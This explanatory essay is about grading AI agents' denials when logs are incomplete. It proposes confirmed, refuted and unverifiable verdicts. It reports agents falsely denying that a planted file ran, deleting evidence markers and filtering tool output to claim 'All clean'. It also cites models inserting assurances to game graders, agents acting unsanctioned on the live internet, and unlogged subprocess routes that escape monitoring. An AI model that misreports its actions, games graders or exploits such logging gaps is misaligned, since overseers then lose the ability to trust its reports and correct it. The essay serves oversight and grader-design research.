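# Grading an AI agent's denials when the logs are incomplete

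## What a denial claims and what a grader can see

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files, search databases and send messages as well as write text. At the end of a task, it usually reports to the person who assigned it, and the report may include denials. A denial is an agent's claim that, within some scope and period, it did not do something, or that something did not happen or does not exist, such as "I did not delete anything" or "the archive holds no earlier version". A grader, which may be a person or a program, can check the report against the logs of the run. When an agent claims to have done something, the grader looks for the corresponding entry. A true denial has no corresponding entry, but a missing entry does not prove that a denial is true, because the log may have failed to record what happened. Where developers train agents on these grades, the way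 graders interpret missing entries affects what agents report.

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) documented a false denial in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*. They gave agents a one-sentence data-processing task in an isolated virtual machine and planted a small Python file in the working folder with the same name as a module in Python's standard library. If Python searches the working folder first, it loads the planted file instead of the real module. When loaded, the planted file wrote a marker to disk and then passed control to the real module, so the task ran normally. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file that appeared, changed or vanished. In one trial, an agent running the model glm-5.3 reported that the planted file had never run. The researchers matched the monitor's log against the agent's commands and counted 19 executions.

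The file ran in 62 of the 90 trials, and 49 of those 62 final reports didn't mention the problem. Of the 13 that did, three denied that the file had run, despite 2, 6 and 19 recorded executions. These three trials all used one harness and a harmless payload, so they can't tell us how often agents deny falsely. They also don't show that the agents lied. In half of the trials, the planted file took the place of a module that other libraries load automatically. Agents wrote an import of that module in only 8 of these 45 trials, but the file ran in 39. An agent that didn't write the import can falsely deny in good faith that the file ran, because nothing it typed named the file.

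### The harness and the record

A model on its own only produces text. A harness, or scaffold, is the software that turns it into an agent by carrying out its tool calls and returning the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two things a grader might examine. The transcript holds the model's outputs, its tool calls and the responses to them, while the outcome is the state of the environment at the end. For example, a travel-booking agent's transcript may end with a claim that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. A grader is any logic that scores some aspect of the transcript or outcome, and can be a test program, a language model with a list of criteria, or a human reader.

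Anthropic calls the transcript the complete record of a trial, which is true for messages. But a program that the agent starts can do a lot without printing anything, and none of that passes back through the harness as a message. It is therefore better to use "record" for anything the grader can read about a run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists traces such as instructions, search queries, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations and messages between agents. A grader may also have file differences, network captures or the logs of an outside server. It matters who wrote each of these. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the harness usually writes the log of its own calls. The monitor in the Python experiment, by contrast, ran outside the agent's environment.

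### From grade to training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. If the grader reads the agent's final report, the wording of the report can earn reward. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) warn that an evaluator who credits a stated success without checking the records rewards the report rather than the work. They point to an earlier project, Qwen-AgentWorld, in which developers trained a model to predict what an agent's tools would return. The model learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, and its scores from the judge rose while its accuracy did not. An agent can write a denial as easily as an assurance of success.

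What training responds to, however, is often not the reward itself. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced, the model produces a group of G answers to the same task, and each answer competes with the others. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines the advantage of answer i, whose reward is rᵢ, as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

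where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. The full objective also caps the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model.

Suppose a grader gives a report 0.5 because nobody could check its denial. If the other three reports in the group earned 1 each, the mean is 0.875 and the unchecked report's advantage is about −1.73. If the other three earned 0, the mean is 0.125 and its advantage is about +1.73. If all four rewards are equal, every report's advantage is zero. A middling reward is therefore not automatically neutral, because its effect depends on the other rewards in the group.

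### Four kinds of denial

The simplest kind of denial is "I did not do X", and the glm-5.3 agent's report is an example. It covers only whether the agent ran a particular file during one task, so a grader knows fairly well what to look for.

An agent that edits one file and then says "I changed nothing else" is making a much broader claim, because it covers every other file the agent could reach. A grader can compare the folder before and after the run, but this misses anything the agent altered and then restored, or created and then deleted. This happened in the Python experiment. The planted file ran in 62 trials, of which six ended with its marker deleted and four with the marker overwritten. An agent running gpt-5.6-luna deleted the marker in one trial and wrote its task summary over it in another. The monitor's running history preserved the earlier events.

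"I searched and found nothing" contains two claims, one about the search and one about the world. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, describes an agent that looks for a postmortem, the written review that follows an incident, searches only the ticket tracker Jira, and concludes that no postmortem exists. The agent did find nothing, but it had no grounds for the wider conclusion because it never opened the place where postmortems are kept. Flynt's test for such cases therefore puts 30% of the score on the answer and 70% on whether the agent looked in the required places. Somebody must list those places beforehand, and both the agent and the grader would miss a document filed somewhere unlisted.

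Human investigators face the same difficulty when they delegate a search. In 2026 Anthropic searched its own transcripts for cases where its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. To save time, it used an agentic search, which missed a set of transcripts from tests that had also turned out to have internet access. In August, staff came across these transcripts while assembling material for an outside evaluator and discovered a fourth incident in them, from January. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

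How hard it is to grade a claim that "no error occurred" often depends on how much of a tool's output the agent kept. *HINTBench* (2026), a collection of agent runs that go wrong without any attacker, includes an easy case in which an upload tool returns three successes and two failures, and the agent reports that all five files went through. The failures are in the transcript. Yang, He and colleagues found a harder case in the logs of real developers' sessions. An agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for mistakes and formatting, but filtered the output to keep only lines containing the word "Checked". That left a summary that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent announced "All clean." A later run found a formatting error. Biome can print the same summary alongside a list of problems, and the filter had removed any lines that could have contradicted the agent's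 claim.

Researchers have so far catalogued mostly false claims of success rather than denials. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a typical case in which an agent reported that all tests passed, but none of the twelve actions in its log ran a test. The grader counts that gap in the log against the agent. If the agent had denied running any tests, the same gap would have counted in its favour. Either conclusion can be wrong if the log is incomplete.

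Yang, He and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 sampled work reports, or 37%. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected, 69% overstated success and only about 4% misstated whether an action had occurred, when, or what it had changed. False denials may be rarer than overstatements of success. But the low figure is weak evidence that false denials about things no log captured are uncommon, because users object to what they notice and are unlikely to notice these.

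### Why one entry refutes and none confirms

Each of the four kinds of denial is a claim that no event occurred within a certain scope, which consists of the kinds of action, the places and the period that the denial covers. Let S be the set of possible events within that scope, E the set of events that occurred during the run, and R the set of events in the record. The denial is then the claim that E and S have no events in common.

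Suppose that the record is authentic, so that everything in R is also in E. If R contains even one event from S, then so does E, and the denial is false. If R contains nothing from S, the denial could still be false. A record may hold thousands of entries for permitted edits, file reads and test runs, all outside S, and still omit an event that falls within S. To conclude that E contains nothing from S, the grader needs the further premise that every event in E that falls within S is also in R. No single entry can establish that the record is complete in this way, and neither can a more careful reading. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) makes this point about its own procedure, in which a verifier must review every page of a log before certifying that something is absent. The review covers only the text supplied, so it does not extend to channels that were not recorded.

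A log entry refutes a denial only if the denied event produced that entry. In one trial of the Python experiment, the agent saved its own report at the exact path where the planted file would have left its marker. The planted file never ran, but a simple checker that inferred execution from the state of that path concluded that it had. The checker agreed with the full audit on the other 89 trials, but in this one it would have marked a truthful denial as false.

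Graders make negative claims too. In an example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an agent sent an external email that required prior approval. No surviving record contained an approval, but the server's log for that hour had been lost in a storage migration. A grader who concluded that no approval existed would be making the same kind of denial that graders assess in agents, with no better justification than an agent has.

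*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by the independent evaluator METR for a risk report on early 2026, lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved some deception as well as overreach. No agent in these cases effectively erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is reassuring about conduct that left a trace, but we can infer little from it about conduct that left none, because an incident is listed only after somebody finds it. METR itself does not rule out worse cases that companies failed to catch.

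### A sandbox with three exits

A coding agent might repair a program inside a sandbox, an environment meant to be closed off from the outside, while working on a repository that includes customer data. It might then end its final report with "I sent no data outside the sandbox." Agents sometimes act beyond their bounds in such settings. When the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 runs.

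Data could have left this sandbox by three routes. The first is the tool gateway, a server that handles the agent's formal tool calls, such as web requests and emails, and logs the destination and content of each. The second is the shell, the command line where the agent types instructions. The harness logs the text of each command and part of its output, but not what a script does while it runs. The third is a subprocess, a program started by another program. For example, the project's test suite might launch a helper that opens its own network connection, which no log would record.

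The denial would be refuted if the gateway log showed an upload of the customer file to an outside address, or if the shell log showed a command that demonstrably uploaded it. If the grader reads both logs in full and finds no transfer, that is good evidence that none went through the gateway, weaker evidence that none went through the shell, and no evidence about the subprocess. Because the denial covers all three routes, it is neither confirmed nor refuted unless the grader can rule out the subprocess in some other way. The agent may not know either, because the output it receives from the harness may not include the subprocess's traffic.

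## The three verdicts and why two are not enough

In the sandbox example, the grader could neither confirm nor refute "I sent no data outside the sandbox", because no log covered the subprocess. Two graders who look at the same records should reach the same verdict, even if one trusts the agent more than the other. The definitions of the verdicts must therefore refer only to the records and to stated assumptions about them.

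### Runs that fit the records

A complete run is a full description of everything that happened during a task, including events that no log captured. Graders never see a complete run. They see records, and many different complete runs could have produced the same records. Let W be the set of all complete runs that fit the records. The verdict on a denial is then

- confirmed, if the denial is true in every run in W;
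- refuted, if the denial is false in every run in W;
- unverifiable, if the denial is true in some runs in W and false in others.

*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) gives three possible answers to whether a system of several agents violated one of its own rules: "supported", "ruled out" and "unknown". A denial is a claim that no violation occurred, so records that rule out the violation confirm the denial, and records that support the violation refute it.

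In Han's main example, agents choose between two answers by weighing reports, and a rule requires them to count copies of the same news story only once. A complete log of the weighing step supports the violation if it shows that the step counted two copies separately, and rules it out if it shows that the step merged them. If only the agents' public messages are available, the verdict is unknown, because a run that obeyed the rule could have produced the same messages. A correct final answer doesn't settle the question either. In one run, the weighing step counted both copies, but the system still answered correctly because the agent that combined the reports had instructions restating the rule and merged the copies itself.

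The verdict depends on which runs the grader includes in W. A grader who includes runs in which the logging software invented every entry will never confirm or refute anything. A grader who assumes that anything missing from the log did not happen will confirm every denial that no entry contradicts. Han therefore treats the assumptions as part of the evidence, which must include the records, where each one came from, which rules and facts of the task apply, and the scope over which the records are complete. Han notes that without a stated scope, a missing record does not show that the event did not happen.

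Knowing how a system behaves can also rule out runs. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they operate, describes an observer who cannot see a certain error. A visible signal always starts two steps after the error and never stops, and it never appears without the error. So the signal proves that the error occurred, and its absence proves that no error occurred two or more steps ago. In another of the notes' examples, the signal may come arbitrarily late. It still proves the error, but however long it is absent, an error may have occurred. A grader can therefore confirm a denial from the absence of an unlogged action's side effects only if the action always produces them within a known time.

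### The sandbox under three sets of records

An authentic gateway log entry showing an upload of the customer file refutes the denial, because every possible run consistent with the records then includes that upload.

If the gateway and shell logs show no transfer, the test suite's helper program may still have sent the file over its own connection, or it may have only run the tests and exited. The logs are consistent with both. The agent's denial would be false in the first case and true in the second, so it is unverifiable.

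Finally, suppose that all traffic leaving the sandbox must pass through a network device outside it, and that the grader has good reason to believe the device recorded everything throughout the run. If the recording contains no outgoing traffic, it rules out every run in which the helper sent the file, and the denial is confirmed. If it contained encrypted traffic that nobody could read or account for, some of those runs would still fit the records, and the denial would be unverifiable.

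A grader with only two verdicts has to count an unverifiable denial as either true or false. Programs that monitor running systems have often, in effect, counted it as true. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, attribute this to a standard assumption that any fact missing from the trace is false. In their example, a rover inspects barrels at a nuclear site, and the monitor checks whether at some point the rover inspects a barrel, finds no cut in it and moves on to the next. Their sample trace shows the rover at the first barrel and then at the second, with no cut recorded, so a standard monitor reports that the property holds. But a rover whose camera had failed could have left the same trace. Ferrando and Malvone therefore give each fact two markers, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false", and the monitor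 treats a fact with neither marker as unknown.

### What removing records can do to a verdict

Servers lose logs, harnesses cut off long outputs, and graders often receive only excerpts. Han worked out how such losses can affect a verdict when they are what Han calls legal deletions. A legal deletion removes some records, leaves the others unchanged, and withdraws any statement of completeness that the remaining records no longer support. Let W be the set of runs that fit the full records and W′ the set that fit the records left after the deletion.

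1. Every run that fits the full records also fits the remaining ones, so every run in W is also in W′.
2. Suppose the remaining records confirm the denial. Then the denial is true in every run in W′, and therefore in every run in W.
3. W contains at least one run, because the run that actually took place fits its own records. The full records therefore confirm the denial too.
4. The same steps with "false" in place of "true" show that if the remaining records refute the denial, the full records refute it as well.

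Removing records can therefore turn "confirmed" or "refuted" into "unverifiable", but it can never turn "confirmed" into "refuted" or the reverse.

The proof assumes that whoever deletes entries from a log also withdraws any statement that the log is complete. Suppose a gateway log contains one forbidden upload and comes with a statement that it lists every request. If somebody deletes the upload but keeps the statement, the log appears to rule out any upload through the gateway, and a grader may confirm a denial that the full log would have refuted. Step 1 fails because the actual run, which includes the upload, no longer fits the records. A grader who knows that part of a log is missing will at worst find the denial unverifiable.

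Han's other result is that the verdict doesn't change if the records removed are all outside a "witness", a part of the records that is enough by itself to confirm or refute the denial. A further legal deletion could reduce the remaining records to the witness alone. The witness gives a definite verdict, and by the previous result any larger set of records must give the same one. Confirmations are much easier to lose than refutations, because the witness for a refutation may be a single log entry with proof of its origin, while the witness for a confirmation must include records that cover the whole scope and the grounds for believing them complete.

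Both results follow directly from the definition, and Han does not present them as new theory. They are useful for testing graders. An examiner can give a grader the records of a run, then the same records with irrelevant entries removed, and finally the records with the decisive entries removed. The verdict should stay the same in the second case and become "unverifiable" in the third. Han found that a language model with a generic prompt often failed both tests.

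The same reasoning applies when records arrive over time. Bollig proves that once a monitor has correctly reached "true" or "false", no further observation can change the verdict. A grader may still have to withdraw a confirmation if a log assumed to be complete turns out to have a gap, but the grader is then correcting an assumption about the evidence that Bollig's proof takes as fixed.

### Why a sound grader must sometimes abstain

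Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* that more careful reasoning cannot always remove the need for a third verdict. They study a monitor that collects reports from several machines, called nodes, and must determine by a deadline whether a violation has occurred. An adversary can delay or drop reports, or silence a node entirely, but cannot forge or alter a report. Any report that arrives therefore proves that the event it describes occurred, but the event may also have occurred if no report arrives.

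Each verdict in this system combines a finding ("violation", "no violation" or "unknown") with a rating of the evidence (intact, degraded, incomplete or unavailable). A verdict that relies on several nodes takes the rating of the worst one. If the monitor finds no violation but its evidence is less than intact, a downgrade rule says it must report "unknown". The rule doesn't apply to a finding of violation, because in the cases studied no later event can undo the proof.

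The rule guards against what Kekatos and colleagues call a silent false all-clear, a report of "no violation" with intact evidence when a violation has occurred. They consider it worse than a missed detection because readers cannot distinguish it from a report about a clean system.

They then define three properties. A monitor is sound if it never issues a silent false all-clear and never reports a violation when there was none. It is decisive if it never answers "unknown", and available if it answers by every deadline. Their theorem is that no monitor can have all three properties if proving a violation requires events from at least two nodes.

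The proof constructs two runs that look identical to the monitor. In the sandbox, suppose a breach occurs only if a helper program reads the customer file, which a file server reports, and sends it out, which a network sensor reports. In the guilty run, the helper does both, but the adversary drops the sensor's report. In the innocent run, the helper only reads the file, so the sensor has nothing to report.

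In both runs the monitor has the file server's report and nothing from the sensor. Reports can take any amount of time to arrive, so the monitor cannot tell whether the sensor's report is late, lost or nonexistent. It must therefore give the same answer in both runs when the deadline comes. If it answers "no violation", it issues a silent false all-clear in the guilty run. If it answers "violation", it raises a false alarm in the innocent one. If it answers "no violation" but rates its evidence as incomplete, the downgrade rule changes the answer to "unknown", which a decisive monitor may not give. A monitor that is both sound and available therefore needs at least three possible outputs, one of which it gives in both guilty and innocent runs.

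The theorem has three conditions, and it may not apply to a monitor if any of them fails. If all the evidence of a violation lies within one node, a monitor on that node can decide without waiting for messages. If reports have a known maximum delay, silence beyond that limit is informative. If there is no deadline, the monitor can wait. In training, a grader usually has a deadline because the learning algorithm needs a reward for each run.

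Kekatos and colleagues also assume that nodes report their own activity honestly and that only delivery can fail. The subprocess in the sandbox example is a harder case because nothing ever reported its traffic. None of the three escapes helps. Waiting longer cannot produce a report that was never written, and reading the logs on the spot reveals no more than reading them remotely. Kekatos and colleagues compare a node that under-reports its activity to one whose reports are lost, but only where an independent witness also observed the events. Without such a witness, the two-run argument still applies, since a guilty run and an innocent run would leave the same logs.

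The researchers tested their design on a swarm of four robots directed by a language model. The runs included nine real violations, each spread over several robots, and in some runs the experimenters dropped a report or jammed a robot. Monitors on the individual robots gave a silent false all-clear for all nine violations, because no single robot had broken a rule. A central monitor that merged whatever reports arrived gave one for three of the violations, and a monitor with the downgrade rule and a way of detecting missing reports gave none. Nine violations is a small sample, and the researchers took the correct verdicts from the same code run on the full set of events. The experiment therefore shows how missing evidence affects the monitors' verdicts, but it doesn't test whether the rules were well chosen.

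### Unfinished runs, broken measurements and vague claims

A grader may be unable to answer for other reasons that look similar but need different remedies. One is that the run is still in progress. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) analyses this case using linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing sequences of events with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". LTL usually describes infinite sequences, but a monitor has seen only a finite beginning. In the paper's three-valued version, a statement is true if every possible continuation satisfies it, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise.

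Bauer and colleagues give the example of a requirement that nothing bad happens before a program calls its initialisation function. The requirement is permanently false if something bad happens first, and permanently true if the program calls the function first. Until one of these happens, the verdict is inconclusive. They argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would be misleading, because it could not distinguish a requirement that the program has met for good from one that it may still violate.

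In this case the record of the past is complete, and only the future is uncertain. Bollig lists complete observation among the standard assumptions of classical runtime verification. Under that assumption, a denial about a finished run could always be judged true or false. A denial is unverifiable when the run is over but the record has a gap. Kekatos and colleagues describe missing events as a reason to abstain, separate from an unfinished run.

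Waiting usually resolves the uncertainty about an unfinished run, but not always. Bollig calls an observation "ugly" if it leaves a question open whatever the monitor sees later. For example, no finite observation can prove or disprove that something happens infinitely often. A denial may likewise remain unverifiable forever if nothing recorded the subprocess's traffic and no trace of it survives elsewhere. It may also be unverifiable only for now, if an outside server kept a log that the grader hasn't yet obtained. A grader should therefore note whether any further record might exist.

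Broken measurements get a separate result, "measurement invalid", which is a finding about the instruments and not about the agent. Before reaching any verdict, Han checks whether records contradict each other or come from the wrong source. For example, the gateway log might attribute a request to a session that the same log shows had already ended, or the grader might have received the log of another run. If Han finds either problem, the remedy is to repair the records or repeat the run. The check has to come first because no run fits contradictory records, so W would be empty. Any statement about every member of an empty set is trivially true, so the denial would count as both confirmed and refuted.

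A claim can also be too vague to check. Even a grader with a perfect record of every edit may be unable to settle "I made no significant changes", because the agent never specified what counts as significant. Either the agent has to restate the claim in checkable terms or a person has to judge it. Some legal conditions also need human judgment. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) tried to automate checks of the privacy rule under HIPAA, the American law on health information. The rule allows a hospital to give a dead patient's information to the police if the hospital believes the death was suspicious. A program cannot determine that belief from a log of messages, so Garg and colleagues mark such conditions as subjective and leave them to a human auditor.

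They distinguish four kinds of information that an audit log may lack: subjective judgements, future events, facts stored on another system, and past moments it failed to record. Their method gives all four the same value, "unknown". This simplifies the logic, but a grader should also record why a value is unknown, since only the last two kinds of gap make a claim unverifiable in the sense used here.

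### Returning the unsettled part

The main contribution of Garg and colleagues is an algorithm that checks a policy against a log. It settles every condition that the log can settle and returns the rest as a residual policy, rather than labeling the whole policy "unknown". When more records arrive, the auditor runs the algorithm again on the residual policy.

In their worked example, the policy is that when a person requests their own record, someone in the records department must send it as soon as feasible and within 30 days. Alice requests her medical record at time 3. The first audit returns the condition that someone must send Alice her record by time 33, along with the general policy for any other requests. By the second audit, the log shows that Bob, from the records department, sent Alice a message at time 11. The algorithm now returns three questions for a human auditor: whether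 the message contained Alice's medical record, and whether it would have been feasible to reply at time 3 or at time 7, the two earlier moments in the log. It also allows for moments between 3 and 11 that may be missing from the log, and for another reply that might satisfy the policy.

Garg and colleagues prove that each audit terminates, that any later version of the log satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies the residual one, and that the residual policy contains only conditions the log leaves unknown. The same logic applies to denials. "I sent no data outside the sandbox" combines three claims: no data left through the gateway, none through a script run from the shell, and none through a subprocess (a program started by another program). If any of the three is false, the denial is refuted. If the gateway log is complete and contains no transfer, the grader can drop the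 gateway claim, leaving only the claims about the shell and subprocesses. The grader then knows which evidence to look for, which would not be clear from the verdict "unverifiable" alone.

The method also prevents hasty accusations. In another of Garg and colleagues' examples, a policy allows the transfer of health information only to the patient's doctor for treatment, or with the patient's prior consent. The log shows that A sent B information about C's medication and that B is not C's doctor, but it has no record of C's consent. If the log is complete for the period, A violated the policy. Otherwise, C may have given consent that the log doesn't show, so the auditor cannot conclude that A violated it. The lost approval for an agent's email in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* raises the same difficulty. Kekatos and colleagues encounter it with the duty to observe every sector of an area,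 because a late report can overturn a finding that nobody observed a particular sector.

How much a program can settle depends heavily on the policy. In Garg and colleagues' formal version, the 84 HIPAA clauses on transmitting information contain 881 basic conditions, 578 of them subjective. The researchers estimate that standard message formats and similar measures would let a program check 402 of the 578. It could then settle every condition in 17 of the 84 clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. These figures count conditions in the text of the law, not how often each would come up in a real audit. *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), the published version of the work, reports that an implementation ran fast enough for practical use on simulated logs.

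### Whether a third verdict lets graders avoid deciding

A grader who answers "unverifiable" every time never confirms a false denial or refutes a true one. Such a grader is useless, but the third verdict could make its answers seem acceptable. Kekatos and colleagues rule this out with a further requirement called liveness. Whenever no event is missing from the evidence, the monitor must give the correct verdict within a bounded delay. A monitor that always answers "unknown" is sound and available but not live. Bauer and colleagues set a similar requirement for monitors of unfinished runs, which must report a violation or a satisfaction as soon as the events so far guarantee it.

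The definitions of the verdicts also leave a grader no discretion. "Unverifiable" is correct only if W contains both a run in which the denial is true and a run in which it is false, so an examiner can require a grader who returns this verdict to describe both. For the sandbox denial, the grader would have to name the subprocess as the route through which data could have left unrecorded. If the network device had recorded all outgoing traffic, the grader could not describe such a route, and "unverifiable" would be a mistake. An examiner can also test graders on runs whose records settle whether the denial is true, and count each "unverifiable" verdict on those runs as an error.

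Describing such a run takes judgement, because nobody can list every run that fits a set of records. Han's software uses specific checks for each kind of violation instead of enumerating W. A grader may miss an obscure route and confirm a denial too readily, or imagine a far-fetched one and abstain without good reason. If the grader has to state the route, others can at least dispute a specific claim.

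Liveness places no obligation on whoever designs the logs. If a harness never records what subprocesses do, a live grader may still return "unverifiable" whenever the agent denies sending data out. Penalising the grader for these abstentions would encourage guessing. The remedy is to record subprocess activity or to ask the agent for a narrower claim that can be checked against the existing records.

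## When a record is complete enough to confirm a denial

To confirm "I sent no data outside the sandbox", a grader has to treat the lack of a logged transfer as proof that no transfer took place. Since the 1970s, database researchers have studied when this inference is safe, and their answer also applies to logs.

### When missing means false

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, distinguished two ways of answering questions from a database. Under the open-world assumption, an answer counts only if the database proves it, and anything the database neither proves nor disproves stays unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, the system treats a simple positive fact as false if there is no proof of it. An airline's database can work this way because the airline enters every flight it runs, so if no entry connects two cities, the airline has no flight between them.

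An agent's log is rarely complete enough for every missing fact to be treated as false, but part of it may be. Under the local closed-world assumption, a missing fact counts as false only if somebody has declared the source complete for that kind of fact. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives the example of a record which shows that a piece of software passed its tests but doesn't mention whether anyone approved its release. If the record is complete for approvals, nobody approved the release. Otherwise, the same entries leave the approval status unknown.

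People who design systems that rely on logs often don't state their assumption that the records are complete. Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, argue that if a system infers from a missing record that no logon occurred, its designers should say for which kinds of event and which period they assume the records are complete. Heinzl and Nissl checked 38 papers on systems that detect intrusions from a computer's activity records. In 28 of them, the researchers either trusted the captured or stored evidence or placed tampering with it out of scope. None specified which conclusions would still hold if records were missing, late or forged.

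A log can also be complete by its own standard and still not cover the denied event. *Foundations for Auditing Assurance*, by Amir-Mohammadian, Chong and Skalka, defines a log as complete if it holds at least the information required by its logging specification, a rule that states what the log should record for any given run. The paper's example is a hospital where staff can override the limits on access to patient files in an emergency, and the specification requires a log entry for every file read after an override. A log that meets this specification can confirm that nobody read a certain file after an override, but not that nobody read it at all, because the log omits ordinary reads by design.

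Let S again be the set of possible events that the denial covers, and let T be the set of possible events for which the record is complete. A record that contains nothing from S confirms the denial only if S is a subset of T. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question of whether any paper at a conference, in any track, has "calibrated retrieval" in its title. It presents the same list of titles, none with the phrase, under three descriptions. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is unknown, because the list is partial. If it is the official index of the main track, the list is complete for that track, but the answer is still unknown because a paper in another track could have the phrase.

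Language-model graders need to be told explicitly whether a record is complete. Min and colleagues gave three small models pairs of questions that differed only in whether the source was complete or partial. When the text stated this explicitly, and the models were given the rule and reasoned step by step, they got 95% to 100% of the pairs right. When only the type of source implied it, they got 6% to 15% right, mostly because they treated partial sources as complete. Belardinelli and colleagues found the opposite error in Mistral Medium 3.5, which answered 96% of their questions correctly overall but only 57% of those where the prompt declared the relevant facts complete and the right answer was therefore "false". It often answered "unknown" instead.

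### What to settle before opening the log

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable if it specifies four things: the policy in question and its version; the actions and period covered; the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers; and the decision rule. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of them. They adapted these requirements from accounting, where a practitioner should accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable.

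For a denial, the policy is the definition of the denied event. Before checking "I sent no data outside the sandbox", a grader has to decide whether requesting a public web page counts as sending data, since even that request carries a few words to an outside server.

The grader should settle these points before looking at the results. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a paper on records of agent evaluations, points out that no single receipt can show that every planned trial produced a final record. Somebody must commit to a list of the expected records before seeing any outcomes. A list compiled afterwards from the records that arrived would always look complete, because a trial that left no record wouldn't be on it.

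An account can be complete without a record of an action that never happened. Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, consider a system that either refuses a requested action or dispatches it. If it refused, the account is complete without a dispatch record. But the auditor needs a record of the refusal to conclude this, since a dispatch record may also be missing because the system lost it.

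Zhao and colleagues add a condition about who writes the records. In their model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its log but never invents any. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. Zhao and colleagues prove that records from the audited party alone can never confirm a denial. The proof has the same form as the theorem that a sound monitor must sometimes abstain. For every innocent run, there is a guilty one in which the audited party left the denied action out of its log, and the grader has the same records in both.

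The proof also covers graders who read an independent record, if the agent could have taken the denied action without leaving any trace in it. It requires only that the log could have left something out, whether or not anyone intended the omission. It therefore applies even in training, where the developer who grades the agent usually also runs the harness and has no reason to hide anything. The log could still lack subprocess traffic, for example, because the harness never recorded it.

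American courts apply a related test under Rule 803(7) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an exception to the general ban on hearsay. The rule lets a party offer the absence of an entry in a business's records as evidence that something did not happen or does not exist. The business must have regularly kept records of matters of that kind, and the records must meet the usual conditions for business records, for example that somebody with knowledge of the events supplied the information at or near the time. The opponent can still keep the evidence out by showing that the source of the information or other circumstances make it untrustworthy.

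"Matters of that kind" serves as a stated scope, and the regular practice gives a reason to expect an entry. But the rule only governs whether a court may consider the missing entry, and the judge or jury then decides how much it proves. A regular practice can have lapses, and the business may be a party relying on its own books. The rule therefore requires less than confirmation does, and is closer to treating partial coverage as a probability.

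### One claim under five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues constructed a case to show how a verdict depends on the available records. In it, a firm uses an agent to summarise documents and email them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", in effect denying that any are sent without approval.

They first turn this into an auditable claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires each such email to have a grant, a permission from the firm's authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and include the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent. Three logs bear on the claim, each with a different writer: the agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of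 grants, and the delivery log of a mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows the agent to email any address and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do but not what it sent in March, so the claim is unverifiable.

In state B, the three logs are consistent for one email. The agent's log lists a grant, the server recorded a user's approval of that grant for the same recipient and attachment, and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later with a matching hash. This email complied with the policy. The claim about March remains unverifiable until the auditor has matched every other delivery to a grant in the same way.

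State C concerns an email to a press address. The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under a user's account, and the gateway recorded the delivery, but the server's log contains no grant for it. Under P-7, a click in the agent's own interface doesn't count as a grant, so this email refutes the March claim. A single entry is usually enough to refute a denial, but here the violation is the lack of a grant, so the refutation holds only if the server's log is complete for the period in which somebody could have issued one.

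In State D, nobody can trace the email's approval because a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour. The auditor can't verify whether the email complied, and reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

In state E, the agent's log is signed, passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments. The gateway lists four from the same account, and the server has no grant for the fourth. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypasses its log, or the log may have dropped the entry. A person may also have used the account, in which case the claim doesn't cover that email. The claim is unverifiable unless another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected, shows who sent the email.

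The press email settles the March claim by itself. Without the email, the claim would still be unverifiable. To confirm the claim, the auditor would need a complete delivery log for March and a valid grant for every delivery the agent made.

### Why signatures cannot show that nothing is missing

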